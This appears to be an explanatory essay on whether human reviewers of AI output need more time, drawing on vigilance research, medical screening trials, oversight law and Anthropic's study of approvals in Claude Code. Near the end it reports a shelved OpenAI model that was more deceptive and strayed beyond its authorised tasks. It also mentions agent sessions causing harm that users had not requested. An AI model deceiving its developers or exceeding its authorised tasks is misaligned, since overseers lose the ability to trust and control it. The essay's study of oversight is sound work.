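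These experiments exposed people to forcing only briefly. The meal task took about 15 minutes and the essay experiment about an hour. Someone who faces the same pause 70 times a day may learn to answer email until it ends. Buçinca and colleagues also excluded 49 of their 260 recruits because they kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Such exclusions are normal in online experiments, but they remove some of the people most likely to sit through a wait without thinking.

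Requiring a first answer is harder to ignore than a pause, and it fits the official's job, since she is supposed to form her own view anyway. But it works only if she has enough time. Su and colleagues cite research by Zhi and colleagues (2026) in which early access to AI helped people think critically when they were short of time, but could make their thinking worse when they had plenty. An official with 35 claims a day could reasonably decide each one before she opens the draft. With 70, she might glance at the €1,900 on the bank statement and enter "refuse". The draft would then match her answer, giving her even less reason to look at the last page.

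## When is extra time the wrong remedy?

Extra time helps a reviewer who would find the error if she kept looking. It does much less, and perhaps nothing, for one who has stopped expecting errors, has been watching a screen for too long, or can't recognise the mistake when she sees it. For some decisions, it may be better not to rely on such a reviewer at all.

### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears, even if they can look for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a target, somewhat as airport staff search X-rayed bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

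People also stopped searching sooner when targets were rare. Confirming that a picture contains no target should take longer than finding one, but they answered "absent" faster than "present". Wolfe and colleagues think that each correct "absent" makes searchers a little quicker to give up on the next picture, until they give up before they would normally have found a target. Fleck and Mitroff saw a similar pattern in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, where people looked for a tool among pictures of toys, birds and clothes. People had been answering about a quarter of a second faster just before targets they missed than just before targets they found.

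Making people wait before they answer hasn't eliminated the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists the enforced wait among several remedies that failed, along with tracking people's eyes and showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't yet looked at.

Fleck and Mitroff had more success with a key that let people reverse their previous answer. When 2% of the pictures contained a target, people with the key missed 10% of the targets, while people without it missed 31%. Apparently many had seen the target but pressed the usual key out of habit. But in a harder search through X-rayed luggage, a chance to correct mistakes reduced the tendency to miss rare targets without removing it.

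Part of the effect is reasonable. Let q be the share of pictures that contain a target. A searcher who wants as many correct answers as possible should report a target only if what she sees is at least

(1 − q) ÷ q

times as likely when a target is there as when it isn't. That threshold is 1 when half of the pictures contain a target, and 99 when one in a hundred does. In the standard model, where the evidence follows two overlapping bell curves, someone who misses 7% of targets at the lower threshold would miss about half of them at the higher one. The volunteers who missed 30% were therefore more willing to report a target than accuracy alone would justify.

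If missing a target does k times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold should be k times lower. For a screener who considers a missed bomb 99 times as bad as an unnecessary bag search, the threshold returns to 1. The low-prevalence effect is dangerous because people seem to adjust more to the target's rarity than to the harm a miss would do.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from everything else didn't reliably change. The drop in willingness didn't differ significantly between experiments with and without time limits. The smallest experiments tended to find the largest drops, so the average is probably too high. Drops were also larger in experiments where people were told after every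 picture whether they were right, and few workplaces give such feedback.

Radiologists show the effect at work, though. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an American hospital over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms there showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed at the hospital.

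The laboratory session lasted about three hours, or less than two minutes a case, so long study of each image doesn't explain why the radiologists did better there. They knew they were in an experiment, which may have made them more attentive. They also raised more false alarms in the laboratory, in 27% of the healthy cases instead of 20%, although that difference could be due to chance.

Boredom may explain more of this than psychologists used to think. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, interrupted 60 people during a search to ask whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. People whose minds had wandered also took longer to answer "absent". So if the benefits office logs how long each file stays open, it shouldn't assume that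 its slowest reviewers are its most careful.

A better remedy is to make errors less rare. Becker and colleagues mixed 50 extra pictures, each containing a target, with the 250 real ones, and pointed out each added target after the person had answered. People then found more of the real targets, with hardly any false alarms. An earlier version of this remedy increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Many countries already require something similar at airports, where software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags.

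The benefits office could plant faulty drafts among the real ones in the same way. But Becker and colleagues found that how much this helped depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. If the office plants only arithmetic mistakes, the official will probably get better at noticing those but not at noticing back pay.

### When the watch goes on too long

People who monitor something for a long time notice less as time passes, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Norman Mackworth began the laboratory research on it in the 1940s, after wartime radar operators had missed submarines. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15.

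After more than 75 years of research, psychologists still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they keep watch (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026, *Advances in vigilance research*). *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes two main possibilities. A tired watcher may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or she may start to demand more evidence before she reports one. An employer would want to know which it is, because rest might restore her ability to detect signals, but a watcher who has become more cautious may need a reason to report them.

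Suppose the benefits official monitors letters that go out by default instead of approving each one. Giving her more time could mean more minutes per letter or more hours at the screen. More minutes per letter would probably help, because vigilance declines more when events come faster, but a longer shift would make things worse. She might do better monitoring for 20 minutes at a time, alternating with a colleague, even though neither would have more time per letter.

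The comparison with radar has limits. Many vigilance experiments use brief signals, which make performance decline more over time. A letter stays on the screen until somebody deals with it, and the official has to read it rather than wait for a blip. Her attention may therefore last longer than a radar operator's, but I wouldn't expect it to last all day.

### When the skill fades

Extra time can't make up for a lack of skill, and a reviewer may lose skill by working with AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. A doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, while software marks suspicious spots on the screen.

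Budzyń and colleagues published the study in 2025, and *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews it. They compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

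The review calls this an early signal, because nobody assigned patients or periods at random. The patients may have differed, for example if doctors used the software for those most likely to have adenomas. The season or some other trend may also have affected the results. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also urges caution about the finding.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped; three improved and three got worse. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while using AI, but showed no clear gain or loss after they stopped.

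Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary, but it could persist in an office where people work with AI every day. The two results may not conflict, since the Norwegian data don't rule out a moderate loss among experienced doctors, and some of the less experienced ones did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

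If skills fade, the obvious remedy is practice. The benefits official could decide a few claims a week without a draft, which would also show her manager whether she still can. Neither colonoscopy study tested practice as a remedy, or whether doctors who had lost some skill could make up for it by looking longer.

### Approving a coding agent's requests

Programmers who use AI agents face both rare errors and long sessions. Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, used to need its user's approval before many of its actions. In August 2026, its maker, Anthropic, replaced most of these approvals with an automatic check for users on several plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the company's reasons. Anthropic sells Claude Code and built the check, so it has an interest in showing that the check does better than people.

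Users approved 97% of the requests. That rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe and an attentive programmer would have approved them too. Finding out whether users were paying attention required giving them a command they should refuse.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and had them work on coding tasks. At some point in each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the rest of this table follows:

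| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the check would have raised the share stopped by barely half a percentage point.

Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person has to approve many requests in a row. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those with the longest sessions may have been less careful from the start.

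The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. More seriously, the comparison covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would score 100%, so a programmer choosing between the two would also need to know how many safe commands each one blocks.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of the sessions with the automatic check. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their mode and an AI model graded the harm.

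### Replace the reviewer, or give her fewer decisions?

One could conclude that people should leave this step to the automatic check, or that they should face fewer and weightier decisions. Supporters of the second view can cite another of Anthropic's figures as evidence that the same people can say no. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval before starting work, users rejected 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of individual requests.

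But plans and single commands differ in more than frequency. A plan is about what the programmer wants, and she is the authority on that, so she may reject one because she prefers another approach, even if she found nothing dangerous in it. She can also read a plan in ordinary language, while the danger in a command may depend on a detail that only a specialist would recognise. And she reviews a plan before the work starts, when changing course is easy, whereas reviewing a command interrupts work she wants to finish.

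Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to frequency. An experiment could measure this by showing the same dangerous commands to people who get five requests a day and people who get a hundred. The testers' results suggest that frequency matters somewhat, but the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Cutting the number of requests would probably leave most of the danger unless the requests also became easier to judge.

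For single commands, the evidence favours the automatic check. The argument about weightier decisions works better as advice on how people should use the attention they save. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a company's customers depend on.

Some Anthropic customers already work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who lets the check handle routine work but verifies by hand every action that touches production infrastructure. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro reviews what the agent writes to other teams before it goes out. Anthropic published these stories to promote the product, and they don't show whether the engineers catch more errors by hand than the testers did. Still, someone who chooses to check an action because she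 fears the consequences is in a better position to catch a mistake than someone clicking "approve" for the eightieth time that day.

### Letting AI decide where people look

There is much better evidence on redirecting human attention from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women compared this with using AI to help decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

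The AI gave every mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored from 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists had the AI's findings to help them.

Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Doctors diagnosed the rest before the next screening. Healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm with AI. Interim results had already shown that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

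That saving shows how the procedure moved their attention. If every mammogram gets one reading and a share h gets a second, the number of readings per woman falls from 2 to 1 + h, which saves

(1 − h) ÷ 2

of the work. A saving of 44% means that h was about 12%. For every 100 women, radiologists did about 112 readings instead of 200, and they did 24 of those on the 12 women at highest risk. They found more cancers with far less total reading time, which is hard to square with the idea that better oversight always needs more of it.

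The trial doesn't prove that the sorting itself helped radiologists find the extra cancers, because they also saw where the AI suspected a tumour, and no group got the sorting alone. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which better screening should prevent, fell by 12%, but this could be chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more favourable, because most of the extra cancers in the interim results were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes.

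### When the AI is confidently wrong

Sorting cases by the AI's score can't direct attention to mistakes the AI makes with confidence. If the AI gives a low score to a mammogram that shows cancer, one reader checks it instead of two, and that reader has less reason to be suspicious.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* found that 26 of the 1,254 breast cancers in a Norwegian sample had received the AI's lowest risk score. Radiologists had found only three of those 26 at screening. The other 23 were found between screenings, so either two radiologists had missed them too or there was nothing yet to see. If a screening programme had let the AI dismiss every mammogram with the lowest score, it would have missed three of the 949 cancers that its radiologists found, and they would not have had to read more than a fifth of the mammograms in the sample.

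A newer version of an AI system won't necessarily fix this. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the system used in the Swedish trial. The newer one gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share stayed at about 45% for cancers that appeared between screenings.

Sorting also makes errors even rarer among the cases that the AI considers safe. In the Swedish trial's interim results, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. If 87% of those cancers were among the 12% of women with the top score, as the Norwegian figure for the older version suggests, then screening found cancer in about one in 22 of those women and roughly one in 1,100 of the others. A radiologist who read only the second group would have to stay alert through more than a thousand mammograms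 for each cancer, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that she would struggle to do so.

Allocating review time by the AI's confidence may be riskier in housing support than in mammography. The AI system may well have been confident about the drafted refusal, and if the office sends the official only the drafts it was unsure about, she will never see this one. She will see it if the office sends her every refusal, whatever the system's confidence. The office could instead send her a random sample of the confident drafts, but if it picks one in twenty, this claimant has a 95% chance of losing his housing support without anyone reading his file.

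## Do laws and employers protect time for review?

Very few rules on AI protect a reviewer's time. EU and UK law requires human oversight to be effective or meaningful, and a rushed check may well fail that test, but neither sets a minimum time per case. Employers can protect review time themselves, but they have to pay for it, while the errors it would prevent often harm other people.

### The EU AI Act

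The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so the benefits office's drafting system would probably count.

Article 14 is about how companies design these systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an overseer must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also enable her to "remain aware" of automation bias. The article doesn't mention how much time she should have for any of this. An official can be aware of automation bias from a training session and still have to handle 70 claims a day.

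Article 26 covers deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use the systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The list doesn't mention time, but a lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes it, and that oversight isn't effective if nobody has time to read the file. I find that convincing, but an employer could reply that the same article preserves its "freedom to organise its own resources".

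The maker of an AI system could also protect time for review through the instructions that come with it. Article 14 allows the maker to specify oversight measures for deployers to carry out, and deployers have to follow the instructions. If the instructions required ten minutes for every refusal, the benefits office would arguably have to provide that time. But software that needs ten minutes of an official's time per letter is harder to sell, so few companies are likely to include such a requirement.

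None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives a committee time to publish technical standards. Regulators will presume that a company following these standards complies with the Act, so a line in them about review time could matter more than anything in Article 14.

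### When a signature doesn't count

Data-protection law already restricts decisions that no human really makes. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

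Offices could easily evade this rule if any signature counted as human involvement, so EU guidelines require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". If the official's eight-second approval is a token gesture, the refusal legally counts as the AI system's decision alone, and the office needs one of the three exceptions. An office can therefore break the law by rushing its reviewers, even though the law sets no minimum review time.

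The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. That makes it slightly easier to argue that an AI-drafted refusal is an automated decision if officials nearly always sign such drafts. But the score in that case came from a separate company, and a court might not extend the reasoning to a draft produced and used in the same office.

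In the largest recent penalty, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million because its software had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, 171 French drivers had complained, and Uber has appealed. Uber called the fine disproportionate and said that people are now involved in these decisions, according to Biçer (2026), in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*. The authority objected to the absence of any human decision, so it didn't have to consider how long a review must take. A case in which Uber's staff each approved several hundred deactivations a day would be harder.

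The UK has loosened its version of the rule. Since 5 February 2026, organisations there may make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, including letting people contest a decision and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A British office whose reviews are a formality may therefore still be acting lawfully if it admits that the decisions are automated and offers a proper review to claimants who ask, though those who don't ask may never get one.

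In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, issued draft guidance that describes meaningful involvement. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026) lists what a reviewer needs, including training, authority to alter the decision and the ability to influence the outcome. The reviewer must also take the relevant data into account. The list doesn't include time or workload, although a reviewer needs time to read data such as a bank statement.

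The ICO also considers spot checks insufficient, because a decision that nobody checks has no human involvement. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that people often do better when they concentrate on fewer cases. If the benefits office approves straightforward claims automatically and sends only the refusals to an official, it will have to treat the approvals as automated decisions and provide the safeguards. That seems reasonable, and better than pretending that somebody read those claims.

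The guidance may still change. The ICO closed its consultation in May, but its November report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* predicts that a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, will take effect no earlier than 2027.

The ICO spoke with 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision making mean for AI*.

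### Guidance that names workload

The Dutch authority that fined Uber has also written the most specific guidance on review time. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), warns that the less time a reviewer has for a decision, the less meaningful her involvement will be. It treats a daily quota as a risk and suggests that employers ask how much time reviewers usually have, how many cases they assess a day, and whether there is a minimum.

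The draft recommends answering these questions by experiment rather than setting a number, on the grounds that "there is no ideal time unit". Before using an algorithm, an organisation should test it with the people who will review its output and measure how long they need. Such a test would have shown the benefits office that a claim takes 12.6 minutes, and the office would have had to explain why it allowed just over six.

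Several of its other suggestions would make reviewers' work less routine, such as having them sometimes decide a case without the algorithm, or mixing random cases in with those it selected. The draft also describes an employment service in Poland where staff knew that the system recorded every change they made, and rarely overruled it for fear of punishment. More time per case might not have made them more willing to overrule it.

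The authority announced its final guidance in July 2025 in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which again says that time constraints can affect a decision. The guidance is practical advice, and an employer can ignore it without breaking any rule. But the authority has told employers to count cases per day, and it is likely to ask for that number when it investigates an employer.

British advice is less clear. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, recommends that human review be "timely, meaningful, and competent". "Timely" normally means soon enough for the person who is waiting, so a manager could quote it to support a higher target.

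### Rules with a number in them

Lawmakers have limited the pace of checking before, in jobs where hurrying was obviously dangerous. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal exposed American laboratories that rushed technicians through cervical smear tests, and Congress passed a law on laboratory standards the next year. Under the regulations that followed, a technician may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must take at least eight hours to examine that many, an average of 4.8 minutes a slide. Supervisors must also set a limit for each technician based on her performance, and laboratories may not use the maximum as a target.

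That last rule is worth copying, because if the benefits office announced a cap of 35 claims a day, managers would soon expect 35 a day from everyone, including the new recruit and the official assigned all the self-employed claimants.

EU aviation rules protect breaks for people who screen X-rays of baggage. A screener viewing an uninterrupted flow of images should normally stop after 20 minutes and not look at any images for at least ten minutes. This fits laboratory evidence that attention declines within the first half hour.

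Both rules suit work that comes in similar pieces, such as smear slides. A claimant's file may have two pages or two hundred, so a fixed cap on claims would give too much time to some and too little to others. An office could instead cap pages, or set an average and let officials divide their time, but neither would guarantee that they use the time to check.

### What employers can do

Ranganathan and Ye, who watched AI fill up people's days at a technology company, propose that employers agree on habits for using it. They recommend planned pauses, such as requiring people to state one argument against a major decision before making it final. They also suggest planning the order of work, for example by holding back notifications that aren't urgent until people reach a natural break. Finally, they propose protecting time for people to talk to each other, since someone who works mostly with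 AI hears few other points of view.

They haven't tested any of this, and only some of it has support from elsewhere. Having to argue against a decision resembles listing the findings that don't fit a diagnosis, which helped doctors with difficult cases. Fewer interruptions should help someone keep her place in a long file, though people answering emails did no worse when interrupted. The case for conversation is mostly common sense. A colleague may well know about back pay, but she may also just say that the draft looks fine.

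Article 14 of the AI Act requires a second reviewer in one case. Nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition in a public place, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this requirement where they consider it disproportionate. The article sets no minimum time for these checks.

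That omission could undo the benefit. Suppose the benefits office has 12.6 minutes of staff time for each claim and can give all of it to one official or half each to two. Take the made-up rates from the earlier example, in which a hurried official approves 80% of wrong drafts and 95% of correct ones, and an unhurried one approves 50% and 90%. A letter goes out only if everyone who reads it approves. If the two hurried officials make their mistakes independently, the results are

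| | Wrong drafts approved | Correct drafts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One hurried official | 80% | 5% |
| Two hurried officials | 64% | 10% |
| One unhurried official | 50% | 10% |

so the office does better with one official who has enough time. Two people who read the same persuasive draft will probably also miss the same things, which would make the pair worse than the table suggests. Real second readers can still be valuable when each has time to look properly. But the Swedish screening trial found more cancers after AI replaced most second readings, so a second reader for every case isn't always the best use of people.

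The best-tested way to protect review time is to allot a set number of hours to each case. The US patent office does this for its examiners, and the study that followed them through promotions suggests that longer allowances lead to fewer weak patents. No comparable study seems to exist for people who review AI output. Any office that changes its daily target could run one fairly easily by giving half its officials the lower target first.

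The World Economic Forum article on oversight instead proposes that rules require employers to show that their reviewers can override a system, not just that a reviewer is present. Planting errors would be a natural way to test this, provided that the office does so while its officials work at their normal pace. An official who catches every error in a quiet training room may still miss some when 60 more claims are waiting.

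### How long AI companies test their own models

The companies that build AI face the same problem when deciding whether to release a new model. Testers look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and then somebody has to approve the release, usually with a date already in mind.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with the newer model o3. METR, an outside group that tested o3, also wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time.

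OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The point about efficiency has some merit, since thousands of automated tests can run at once, and a week of testing in 2025 may have covered more than a month did in 2023.

But automated tests mostly find what someone already knew to look for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If so, a week would have been too short to find them, unless the automated tests happened to cover them. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. Nobody outside the company can check what the shorter tests missed.

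More recently, OpenAI held back a model because of its test results. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

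This is good evidence that a company under heavy commercial pressure can still say no, but weaker evidence that it will protect time for review. OpenAI stopped because the tests found a problem, and even a short test can find a problem that is easy to see. It would be harder to delay a release to give testers another month when the model has passed every test so far. OpenAI also had a replacement soon afterwards, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

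### Why a firm may not slow down alone

Suppose two AI companies can each test for one month or three, and whichever releases later loses customers to the other. Testing for one month wins customers if the other company takes three, and avoids losing them if it takes one. Both therefore test for one month, though each would prefer that both took three.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks, that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. Even so, a company's safety standards are a weaker commitment if they depend partly on what its least careful competitor does.

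Ordinary employers have a similar problem with customers who want quick answers. They also have a problem inside the firm, because managers can count letters sent but not errors avoided. A department that slows down therefore looks less productive immediately, while any benefit shows up later, if at all.

Errors cost employers money too, because staff have to redo the work and answer complaints, and the employer sometimes has to pay compensation. Ranganathan and Ye warn, in an article excerpted in beSpacific's *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work* (2026), that an early surge in productivity can give way to lower-quality work and staff turnover. A company that releases a model too early may have to withdraw it. One could therefore argue that an employer that thinks far enough ahead will protect review time without any law.

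How far this goes depends on whether the errors come back to the employer. Suppose extra review costs h a day and prevents k errors. If a share s of those errors would have come back, and each of these would have cost the employer c to put right, then the extra review pays for itself only if

k × s × c > h.

Suppose the benefits office hires a second official for €250 a day, so that each can check 35 claims properly, and this prevents two wrong refusals a day. If every wrongly refused claimant appealed, hiring her would save the office money as long as an appeal cost it more than €125. If only 5% appealed, the share Cigna expected for its denials, an appeal would have to cost more than €2,500.

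The reply is therefore strongest for errors whose consequences the employer can't escape. A software company has to fix code that fails at three in the morning, and a bank that approves a bad loan loses the money. The reply is much weaker for a wrong refusal, because the tenant who loses his housing support bears most of the harm and can't take his claim to a more careful office.
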